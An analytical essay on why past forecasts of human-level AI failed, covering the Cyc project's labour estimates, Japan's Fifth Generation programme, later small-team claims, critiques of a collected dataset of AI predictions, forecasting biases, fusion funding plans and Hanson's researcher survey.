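or about 150 person-years at 200 working days a year. Thirty people could do it in five years, which fits the schedule of 1988 to 1993. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had nine times as many articles, each about five times as long, so at the same speed it would take 6,750 person-years.

The 150 person-years cover only the copying. The researchers planned to do the first 1% of the articles and the first half of the common sense themselves, and expected this to go much more slowly.

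The copying would also be quick only if later articles needed few new common-sense frames. In the autumn of 1985, an average new article still required dozens. The team guessed that this would fall to about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles, a drop of more than a hundredfold that nobody had yet seen. At 0.1 per article, the whole encyclopedia would add about 3,000 frames, compared with 720,000 at two dozen per article.

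Lenat and colleagues said in advance what would count as failure. If they could not represent one article of each type after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". If the encyclopedia was nowhere near finished after about a decade, they would need to do serious replanning. They also proposed connecting Cyc to other AI programs and measuring how much those programs improved, which is a much better test of common sense than counting articles.

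### What the first hundred person-years bought

Lenat soon raised the price. In 1986 he estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. (Some accounts of the 1986 estimate give 350 person-years instead.)

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had used a person-century of effort since 1984, an average of about nine full-time people. Its staff had written about a million axioms by hand, using about 100,000 concepts. Two of the axioms are that you have to be awake to eat and that you can't remember events that haven't happened yet.

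This was nominally four times as many rules as the 1986 estimate, for a tenth of the labour. But the number of rules turned out to be a poor measure of work. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and Lenat pointed out that the team could have entered about a million separate facts of the form "doctors are rarely plumbers", but wrote one general rule instead. He therefore called the precise number of assertions a red herring. He later estimated that writing and debugging a proper rule took about 80 minutes. At that speed a million rules would take more than 800 person-years, so most of the million must have been much simpler.

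The team had also thrown away a lot of work. Frames are fine for saying that coke is grey, but Lenat found them awkward for saying that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, or that one country believes another wanted something. The team replaced them with a more expressive language based on formal logic. It had also given each assertion a number for how certain it was, but stopped when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. It had first put all the assertions into one pool, but later had to mark the contexts in which each one holds. For example, you can usually see people's noses, but not in total darkness.

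These are all problems of representation. Lenat and colleagues had said in 1985 that the field understood representation well enough. They had acknowledged that they might need to redesign the language if it didn't settle down, but they included no time for this in the 150 person-years. Turing, by contrast, had said that his estimate assumed no work would be thrown away.

By about 1990 the team had also decided that the important knowledge was what an encyclopedia leaves out because everyone knows it. This makes sense, but it removed the only natural limit on the job. A desk encyclopedia has 30,000 articles, and nobody knows how many things it leaves out. In 1995 nearly all the team's daily work was adding specialised contexts, such as weddings, camping trips and supermarket shopping, and there was little sign that it was running out of common-sense knowledge to add.

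### How much would be enough

From the start, Lenat planned for people to enter only part of Cyc's knowledge by hand, which he compared to priming a pump. Once it had enough, Cyc would learn the rest by reading, and after reading everything it would do its own experiments. The remaining effort therefore depended on how much knowledge people had to enter before Cyc could learn by reading.

In 1991 Lenat and the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum collected several rough calculations that all seemed to give about a million concepts. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each and got 900,000. Minsky guessed that people learn four concepts per waking hour until they are 21. The total is usually given as 800,000, but learning that many would take more hours than there are in 21 years. With sixteen waking hours a day, the total is about 490,000.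 Another calculation was based on the assumption that each of a trillion brain cells links one pair of concepts. A million squared is a trillion, so that allows for a million concepts. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, the same method gives fewer than 300,000.

A factor of two or three is not bad for calculations this crude. The trouble is that they estimate how many concepts an adult has, and the project needed to know how many statements about those concepts a program requires before it can learn by itself. Lenat's published targets for that were much less stable:

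| Year | Target | Expected date | Size of Cyc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | At least 250,000 rules for a complete system | – | – |
| 1991 | About 10 million facts, after which reading would beat hand entry | 1994 or 1995 | – |
| 1995 | About a million axioms, as a critical mass for learning | Transition under way | About 1 million |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions, as many as a typical person knows | 2007 | About 1.5 million |

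The endpoints differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, Cyc passed the first and third targets without starting to learn on its own, and by 2017 it had about 24.5 million assertions, well past the second target. Lenat could always reply that Cyc needed more knowledge first. He had no theory of how much it needed, so no number of assertions below 100 million could show that the approach had failed.

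Douglas Lenat was more candid about the odds than Cyc's targets suggest. In 1995 he wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had started the project in 1984 knowing they had little chance of success, but had seen no alternative. The project's numbers are best read as estimates of what an attempt would require.

*Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The labor was about thirteen times the 1985 estimate of 150 person-years, but it exactly matched the upper figure in Lenat's second estimate, from 1986. The number of rules was 120 times the 1986 minimum. The project therefore received the full effort Lenat had estimated in 1986 and followed roughly the path he had chosen, but it did not produce a machine with a person's common sense.

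### What Cyc could do

In 1995 Lenat described several working prototypes. One checked databases for entries that violate common sense, such as employees who were listed as hired before they were born, or who seemed to be charging dinner in several cities on the same night. Another let a user sketch an empty table and searched databases to fill it in. Cyc could also find captioned pictures by reasoning about what the captions meant. These tasks are useful, but they don't require a program to understand very much at once.

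The project became a company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) presented Cyc as ready for practical use after 31 years. Its knowledge included the facts that Isaac Newton is dead and that a dropped apple falls. Lenat said most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge in fields such as finance and cancer medicine. One application helped the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, find patients for clinical studies.

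Staying in business for three decades is some success, since most AI companies of the 1980s did not. But Cyc's known commercial uses look like ordinary expert systems and database integration, which other companies sell without a store of common sense. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence and says that Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. Cycorp released a small part of the knowledge base to the public in the early 2000s but withdrew it in 2017. Cyc also never competed on the public benchmarks used for other AI systems. The public therefore never learned how much Cyc improves other programs, which was the test that Lenat and colleagues proposed in 1985.

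Other retrospectives are more favorable. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he says he never managed to use it. He has spent much of his own career making knowledge computable, which made him an unusually sympathetic potential user. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models, but argues that someone still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason with it, as Lenat tried to do.

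Gary Marcus may be right that explicit reasoning has advantages, but Lenat's reason for thinking that hand entry had to come first is harder to defend. In 1995 he gave examples of sentences that he said statistics about words could not resolve. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated," it means the demonstrators. Language models now handle such sentences routinely and learned to do so from text, so the chicken-and-egg problem that justified the whole budget had another solution.

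A defender could also say that nobody ever funded Cyc at full scale, which is partly true of the first decade. The 1985 plan called for ten to fifty data enterers plus the researchers, but a person-century over eleven years is an average of about nine people. It is a weak defence of the project as a whole, because 2,000 person-years over forty years is an average of fifty people. If there is a parallelisation penalty, spreading the same labour over more years should even have helped. At λ = 0.5, fifty people working for forty years make about 283 units of progress, while four hundred people working for five years make only 100.

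The better version of this defence is that 2,000 person-years was too small a budget. Cyc's 30 million rules took one person-year per 15,000. At that rate, the 70 million rules still missing from the 2001 target would take another 4,700 person-years and cost about $470 million. Large AI companies could easily afford this, but they would need some reason to expect the next 70 million rules to do what the first 30 million had not, and Cyc's history doesn't provide one.

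### The Fifth Generation

Cyc got its first decade of funding because of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Japan announced the plan in 1981, as Muehlhauser recounts, and the United States responded by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas, which then employed Lenat's team.

The Japanese planners wanted computers that could reason over large stores of knowledge, translate between languages and talk with their users. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them, and they built computers with many processors to do this quickly. By 1992 the government had spent about $400 million. The computers worked, but they did not hold conversations or translate as planned, and ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap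 that there was little demand for specialized ones. The ministry in charge eventually offered the software free to anyone who wanted it.

Allowing for inflation, $400 million in the 1980s was worth roughly $110 million in 1962. That puts the Fifth Generation near the bottom of Good's 1962 price range, which started at about $50 million. Like Cyc, the project received its budgeted money and time, and its engineers met most of their hardware goals. But they had no way to get from fast logical inference to understanding, and the budget included no estimate for finding one.

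### Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Carmack

Later small teams had much less money but made claims at least as bold. In 2006 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". He used "singularity" to mean the point when machines more intelligent than people start to transform the world. He already had a design, called Novamente, and thought what was missing was a serious, well-funded effort to build something like it.

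Goertzel was wrong if the ten years started with the talk, because they ended in 2016, but it is hard to say when they started if the count begins when people really try. In 2008 he and his colleagues turned part of Novamente into OpenCog, an open-source project that has relied mostly on small grants and volunteers. In 2017 his company SingularityNET raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens, though not all of the money went to OpenCog. The team later rebuilt the system from scratch as OpenCog Hyperon, which reached an early test release in 2024. That year Goertzel said human-level AI could plausibly arrive in three to eight years. Neither OpenCog nor Hyperon has come close to human-level AI.

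Goertzel's condition, "if we really, really try", is much vaguer than Lenat's 2,000 person-years. Goertzel can fairly say that nobody has given his design anything like that budget, but the need to rebuild OpenCog suggests the design was less finished in 2006 than he believed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in 2000. Its original purpose was to build superintelligence. He wanted a small team to write a "seed AI", a program good enough at programming to improve its own code and then do most of the remaining work. In 2001 he expected the final version to become more intelligent than people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

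The whole range has passed, and the institute did not produce a seed AI. Yudkowsky withdrew the forecast long before 2020. He told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he did not share. His main reason was that he no longer believed a superintelligence would naturally be good, so building one quickly now seemed to him a terrible idea. This had little to do with the amount of work required. The institute turned to the question of how to make such a machine safe, and MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

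So nobody ever spent the effort on his original path. His early writings are evidence of how confident a talented person can be about a program he has not written, but they are weak evidence of how many person-years a seed AI would take.

In 2022 John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, said that the program for a human-level AI would probably be tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write. He thought the field was missing perhaps half a dozen important ideas, each simple enough to fit on the back of an envelope. He founded Keen Technologies to look for them and raised $20 million.

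If a line has forty characters of eight binary digits each, Carmack's 50,000 lines come to 16 million digits, about a sixtieth of what Turing allowed for the imitation game. Carmack thinks a program this short will be enough because he expects the machine to learn nearly everything, as Turing's child machine would have done. He may well be right about the length, since the programmer Andrej Karpathy has published code that trains a small language model in about 600 lines.

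But that example also shows why a program's length is a bad guide to the effort behind it. The field took decades to find out which 600 lines to write, and they are useless without a lot of text and computing power. Someone who knew Carmack's half-dozen ideas could perhaps write the program within a year. His estimate doesn't include the time needed to come up with the ideas, which is the part McCarthy assigned to the Einsteins.

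In 2025 Keen showed a robot that learns to play old Atari games by watching the screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. This is interesting work on learning in real time, but it is still a long way from human-level AI. Carmack had suggested that the first signs of human-level AI might appear around 2030, so it is too early to judge his estimate.

Carmack will also find it harder than the others to blame his funding. Goertzel has always wanted more money, and Yudkowsky gave up on the project he wanted money for. Carmack said in 2022 that he could have put up the $20 million himself, but took other people's money because it would make him more disciplined. He also chose to keep the team small. If Keen has nothing to show in the 2030s, he could still say that the ideas were harder to find than he thought, but he would be admitting that the estimate was wrong.

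## The collected record of predictions and the reasons for its errors

Simon, Good and Goertzel all named dates that passed, but people may remember their predictions because they were so wrong. Checking whether they were typical requires a collection of predictions that weren't chosen for their errors. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter tried to assemble one for the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, by searching the literature, and gathered 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, then analysed the 95 that included an estimate of when a machine with roughly human abilities would arrive.

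Some of these 95 predictions were ranges, others were dates with even odds, and a few were about superintelligence or AI slightly below human level. Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. For a range he took the midpoint, and for a group of experts he took the median expert's estimate. If someone predicted some kind of AI by a certain date and gave no other estimate, Armstrong used that date.

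The research group AI Impacts later revised the collection, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives an example of how these rules can mislead. People who say that AI will come "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's rules could put the second prediction fifty years earlier because it looks like a range. The rules also discard conditions, so they record a forecast that AI will take twenty years with generous funding as simply twenty years.

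### What the first analysis found

The most obvious result was disagreement. Two experts' dates were often fifty years apart, and seven of the 95 predictions fell after 2100. At most a few of these people could be right, so most had to be wrong by decades.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular explanations for bad predictions. One is the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only twelve of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is about what chance would produce, since an eleven-year window would contain 22% of the predictions if the gaps between predicted arrival and expected death were spread evenly over fifty years. AI Impacts later tested the law too and found practically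 no correlation between people's ages and how far off they thought AI was (r = −0.017).

The other explanation is that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, which is close enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to refute them during their current careers. This explanation fit the recorded predictions better. Of 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. They called the expert figure weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

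Forecasters could produce a cluster like this without being evasive. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited, should put the even-odds date about 23 years ahead. If AI hasn't arrived ten years later, they should still put it about 23 years ahead. This is close to Davidson's point that decades of failure should only slightly lower the estimated chance of success in the next year.

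Armstrong and Sotala based their harshest conclusion on two comparisons, neither of which holds up. They judged that the experts' predictions looked much like the non-experts', and that both looked much like the 15 predictions that had already failed. They inferred that experts added nothing and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the old ones.

### A misread column and a biased comparison

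Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether a person is an expert. It has one for whether a prediction rests on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or a philosophical argument. In that column, 62 predictions have this label and 33 don't, the same numbers Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had probably misread the column.

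Because of the mistake, Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article about Minsky, counted as an expert, while the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter did not. Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good and three others counted as both experts and non-experts, because they had given reasons on one occasion and relied on intuition on another. Given this overlap, it isn't surprising that the two groups gave similar answers.

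Armstrong then redid the analysis with AI Impacts' classification of the predictors. It separates people who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers:

| Group | Median year, statements since 2000 | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
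| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, though Armstrong saw a tendency in every group except the "others" to predict AI in 10 to 25 years. He warned that the data were very sparse. The sample included only thirteen AGI researchers, so the 54% figure for them represents seven people.

A subtler problem with the comparison with failed predictions is that they include a disproportionate share of short-range ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains this with a made-up example, adapted here. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. If AI has not arrived by 2011, six of the twelve predictions have failed: three ten-year, two twenty-year and one thirty-year. Ten-year predictions make up half the failures but only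 a third of all the predictions.

Failed predictions should have shorter time horizons than the whole collection even if forecasting habits never change. If the two groups have similar horizons, as Armstrong and Sotala reported, then recent predictors must have given fewer distant dates than earlier ones. This suggests that old and new predictions differ, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. Fifteen failed predictions are also too few to establish much about the distribution of their horizons.

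AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found that they looked a quite similar number of years ahead. The six oldest, all from before 1980, were more optimistic. Each expected AI in less than thirty years, which was the median for the collection. If the early predictors had been no different from the later ones, all six would have fallen below the median only about one time in 64.

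### Who is in the collection

AI Impacts had cut the 95 predictions to 65 by then. It removed duplicates, statements that weren't really about general AI, and repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years. It also removed a few large surveys that the original collection had counted as one prediction each. Even so, Muehlhauser argued in 2016 that about 70% of what remained came from only three sources:

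- Five predictions are from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- Eighteen are from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s.
- Twenty-three are from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

(Muehlhauser puts another 29 under "other", which would make 75 predictions rather than 65 and reduce the share to 61%. His 70% fits if the 29 should have been 19.)

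Kruel's interviewees were varied, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and a historian. But they answered much the same questions at about the same time, so their answers are more like a small survey than 23 independent forecasts. The futurists had been discussing AI with one another for years. One of them, Yudkowsky, co-founded the institute that commissioned the collection. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other friends, for example in mainstream machine learning, would have found quite different predictions.

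The collection also includes only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. We can therefore learn almost nothing from it about what researchers expected during the expert-systems boom of the 1980s.

The main findings that still hold are that predictors disagree and that the Maes-Garreau law fails. Predictions still cluster weakly at around twenty years ahead, but this may only be a habit of AGI researchers and futurists. The early scientists who published dates seem to have been unusually optimistic, but the evidence for this is only six predictions. The claim that experts do no better than non-experts is no longer supported, though nobody has shown that experts do better either. Comparing the dates could never have settled the question, because most of them were still in the future and the non-experts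 may have got theirs from experts.

### When expert judgement works

Armstrong and Sotala had another reason to distrust the experts, which the spreadsheet error doesn't affect. Psychologists such as James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein have found that experts do best when they repeatedly face similar problems, can break a problem into parts, agree about what they are looking at, and quickly find out whether they were right.

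The main reason for the errors seems to be a lack of feedback. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts a year and finds out the next day whether it rained. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years will learn the result of perhaps two such predictions in a career, and by then the field has changed so much that the lesson may no longer apply. Forecasters also have no earlier arrivals of human-level AI to practise on.

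The experts don't agree on what they are predicting. Kruel asked his interviewees about AI "roughly as good as humans". AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) quotes the AGI researcher Pei Wang, who took the phrase to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, regardless of what it can do. Nilsson instead estimated when AI could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Most surveys leave no room for such explanations, so the two answers would have gone into the same average.

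According to Armstrong and Sotala, AI timelines clearly meet only one of the conditions, that people expect and tolerate some errors. Forecasters could meet another by breaking the problem down, but surprisingly few do. Even breaking it down doesn't always prevent errors, as Lenat's first estimate for Cyc showed.

Experts can predict some things. AI Impacts points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson and that chemists routinely predict how reactions will turn out. Its staff had not investigated how badly experts do when their performance is called "poor", or whether AI is one of the fields where they perform poorly. Individual forecasts could also be badly wrong and still be informative on average.

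Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind and insight. Grind is work that people know how to do and just have to get done. People are fairly good at predicting how long it will take, even when it is creative. For example, publishers' release dates for new video games are often too early but seldom wildly wrong. Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. Predicting when someone will find a missing idea in AI is harder still, because researchers don't know what the idea is.

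McCarthy made the same distinction when he spoke of Einsteins and a Manhattan Project. A person-year estimate is naturally an estimate of grind, so whoever makes one has to argue that only grind remains. Armstrong and Sotala think that proponents of scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer argue this convincingly. They found that people who expect AI as soon as computers match the brain's speed often don't argue it at all.

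### The planning fallacy

People underestimate how long work will take even when only grind remains. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go smoothly despite knowing that similar projects ran late. In 1994, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to need about 34 days and took more than 55. Outsiders are less prone to this error, so Armstrong and Sotala trust managers' estimates most when the managers aren't directly involved in the work.

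Software projects often run over too. Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen reviewed the available surveys in 2003 and found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule. The average overrun was about 30–40%.

An overrun of that size explains very little of AI's early record. It would turn Simon's twenty years into 28 and move his date from 1980 to 1988. Sixty-six years after his prediction, machines still can't do all the work that people do, so his estimate was already too short by a factor of more than three. The students' theses overran by more than the software did, but even their ratio of about 1.6 would move Simon's date only to the early 1990s.

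The comparison makes the planners' estimates look too accurate in one respect, because nobody can measure the final overrun of a project that, like Cyc, never reaches its goal. Still, the people who ran those software projects mostly knew how to write the program they had promised, whereas Simon did not. Adding 40% to an estimate doesn't correct it if the estimate leaves out the hard part.

### The first-step fallacy

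The early researchers had reason to think they knew how to build human-level AI, because their first programs worked. The first-step fallacy is to treat such a success as a share of the whole distance to the goal. Suppose a team spends two years on a program that talks sensibly about toy blocks, and judges that this is a tenth of the way to a program that can talk about anything. The team will expect to need eighteen more years. If the program is only a hundredth of the way, the remaining time at the same pace is 198 years, and the team can't tell which fraction is right by looking at the program.

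Progress also may not continue at the same pace. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes described the fallacy of assuming it will, and blamed the combinatorial explosion for the slowdown that usually came at the next step.

When Danny Hillis, later a designer of parallel computers, visited MIT's AI Lab as a first-year student in 1974, it seemed to be growing explosively, and general intelligence did not seem far off. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". This is one man's memory, but it fits Lighthill's observations and what Minsky and Papert told their funder.

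The first-step fallacy is easy to identify afterwards but hard to avoid at the time, because some early successes do lead to further progress. Someone who dismissed every early success in AI as a toy would have been right about the blocks program but wrong about the small neural networks that led to today's language models. Researchers can tell the two apart by making the problem larger and seeing how quickly the required computation grows. Most of the early optimists published their predicted dates before anyone had tried this.

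### Who speaks up

Besides these errors in what people believe, there are biases in whose beliefs get published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect early dates to be over-represented. A person who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than one who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print that book.

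Collectors of predictions can make this worse. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, and those who expect it later may see no need to. The original collection had this kind of bias even where both views were on record. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the collection counted only Kurzweil's side as a prediction.

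Surveys should be less affected by this, since the respondents didn't choose to announce a prediction. Survey medians are later than public statements from similar groups, by roughly a decade or less. AI Impacts calls this a rough estimate, and the individual comparisons vary a lot. One survey's median was 23 years later than the comparable statements, while the median for the AGI researchers in Kruel's interviews was two years earlier.

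The gap was probably larger in the early days. Most researchers in Michie's 1972 survey expected adult-level AI to take more than twenty years, and according to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, only one expected it within ten. The predictions published by six early scientists were therefore a poor guide to what their colleagues expected.

Selection also occurs before anyone makes a prediction, because people who think AI is achievable soon are more likely to go into AI, and those who think the same of general intelligence are more likely to go into AGI research. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this could make AGI researchers' predicted dates too early by up to two decades, roughly the gap between their predictions and those of other AI researchers.

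That is an upper limit, because AGI researchers may know more about AGI. Other AI researchers may also be too pessimistic, because they chose to work on something else. It would help to ask students for their timelines before they choose a field and again ten years later. If those who went into AGI research were already more optimistic as students, selection would explain most of the gap.

The need for funding gives researchers a reason to exaggerate even if they know better. Patrick Winston, who was running MIT's AI Lab, said in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This is unusually good evidence because he was talking about his own field and had nothing to gain from the admission. He also worried that the new AI fad would end in disappointment.

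But the need for funding can also make researchers cautious. In 1984 senior researchers held a panel discussion to warn their colleagues against overselling, because they feared that disappointed funders would bring on what they called an "AI winter". Minsky and Papert admitted in a request for money that programs hardly matched a small child. Funding probably explains some of the boldest claims better than it explains the average one.

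A forecaster's financial interest in a forecast is not enough reason to dismiss it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this case for the leaders of today's AI companies, who want to raise money and attract attention but also see new systems before anyone else. 80,000 Hours considers them among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, though still too optimistic.

### Fusion and the missing money

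Optimists whose predicted dates have passed often blame a lack of funding. This excuse is hard to test with AI forecasts because very few of them state a budget. Fusion power is a better test because its planners once published a date for each level of funding. It also has the same reputation for always being a few decades away.

They did so in ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). ERDA was the US Energy Research and Development Administration, and the goal was a demonstration reactor that would show fusion power to be safe, reliable and competitive. The plan described five programmes:

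| Programme | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|
| Level-of-effort research, at an arbitrary budget | Possibly never |
| Moderately expanding | Early 21st century |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 |

Even the last programme, in which officials would grant every reasonable request at once, would have taken about fourteen years. The planners evidently thought money could speed up the work only to a limit, like Trammell's ceiling on useful research effort. They expected to build a series of ever larger machines, and they had to learn from each one before they could finish the next.

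The plan put the total cost from 1978 onwards at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars. Spread over the 21 budget years to 1998, that is an average of about $710 million a year. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, reports what the programme actually received in several later years. Adjusting his figures for consumer prices gives this comparison:

| Fiscal year | Actual budget | In 1978 dollars | Share of planned average |
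|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $318 million | About $160 million | 22% |
| 1995 | $365 million | About $155 million | 22% |
| 1996 | $244 million | About $100 million | 14% |
| 1997 | $225 million | About $90 million | 13% |

Fusion budgets were larger before they began to decline around 1980. In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a twenty-year, $20 billion effort, but no administration carried it out. The United States built the first large machine, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, but none of the major ones that were supposed to follow it. In 1996 Congress told the programme to concentrate on science instead of a schedule, and the managers dropped their target date.

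The fusion planners said that a reactor might never be built if funding was low enough. Funding fell far below the level of the aggressive programme, and no reactor was built. Armstrong's rules for AI predictions would have turned the planners' overall range of 1993 to 2005 into a prediction for 1999 and counted it as a failure. That would be unfair to them, and the rules may have been unfair to some of the 95 AI predictions in the same way.

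The funding shortfall can excuse the missed date, but it doesn't show that the aggressive programme would have worked, because nobody tried it. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Fusion* that "formidable physics and engineering problems" remained. The planners wrote that their dates depended heavily on how optimistic one was about the technical results. They also estimated that the United States accounted for only a third of the world's effort, and no other country has built a demonstration reactor either.

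Stephen Dean thinks that American researchers would probably have achieved ignition, a fusion reaction that keeps itself going, with magnetic fusion by 2004 if they had been allowed to build a machine proposed around 1990. He chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he is hardly a neutral judge. Scientists at the National Ignition Facility did get the machine they had asked for, a multi-billion-dollar laser built with defence funding. They aimed to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010 and first succeeded in December 2022, about twelve years late.

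AI forecasters can blame a missed prediction on insufficient funding, as the fusion planners did, only if they named the required budget beforehand. Good comes closest because he named a price. Lenat can't use this excuse because he eventually got the labour he had asked for.

### Does the old record count against new methods?

Many current forecasters extrapolate trends in computing power or in the tasks that AI systems can complete, rather than relying on intuition. They can reasonably argue that Simon's mistakes are little evidence against their own forecasts.

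The early predictions came from a handful of people with hardly any data. Modern forecasters can check parts of their work every year, a kind of feedback Simon never had. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that trends in computing power, investment and the returns to larger models are informative about what comes next. Language models mostly drafted this RAND report, and researchers directed and checked them.

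But this feedback is about the inputs, and a forecaster can predict computing power correctly every year and still be wrong about how much human-level AI requires. Sarma and colleagues also note that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts against which to calibrate its methods, so nobody knows how well the new ones predict human-level AI. Moravec and Waltz were already extending trends in computing power to the level of the human brain in the 1970s and 1980s, and they too had to assume that no missing idea would delay human-level AI once the hardware was ready.

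The relevance of the old record therefore depends on the type of error. A forecast from a model that takes its growth rates from data is less prone to the planning fallacy than a researcher's guess about his own project. The modeller can still commit the first-step fallacy by treating success on a set of test problems as a measure of how much of the distance to human-level AI has been covered. Selection bias also remains, because modellers choose the assumptions, and people who model when AI will arrive tend to think it might arrive soon.

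The same reasoning applies to sceptics, whose past errors don't discredit everyone who is pessimistic now. Lighthill was wrong about handwriting, but that is little reason to dismiss someone who doubts language models today for different reasons.

To correct for the biases, a reader in 2015 might have added the full two decades to the AGI researchers' median of 2033, giving 2053, almost the same as the other AI researchers' 2051. But this correction assumes that the AGI researchers knew nothing the others didn't, and 2033 is still seven years away.

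## What surveys of AI researchers ask and find, 2006 to 2026

Surveys avoid some of the publication bias in the collected predictions, but nearly all organisers have asked when human-level AI will arrive, and hardly anyone has asked how much work is left. The economist Robin Hanson came closest to asking this. Starting in 2012, he asked experienced AI researchers what share of the distance to human-level abilities their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years.

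### Hanson's question

Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he went back to a conference on probability methods in AI, where the most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing an important event in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other people at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

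He went on asking at conferences and private events until 2017 and collected about fifteen answers. He wanted people to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because with hindsight one can always pick out an area that has done well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers. If a subfield covers a share *f* of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years at the same pace, and 20/*f* − 20 years remain. Here is what that gives for some of them:

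| Subfield | Respondent | Share covered in 20 years | Years remaining at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | Already past human level | 0 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
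| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the median of all the answers at 372 years from 2020, or 2392. An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces this figure, because covering 5% of the distance in twenty years implies 400 years in total, of which 28 had passed by 2020. Of the nine respondents who commented on the pace, four thought progress was speeding up, three thought it was steady, and two thought it was slowing down.

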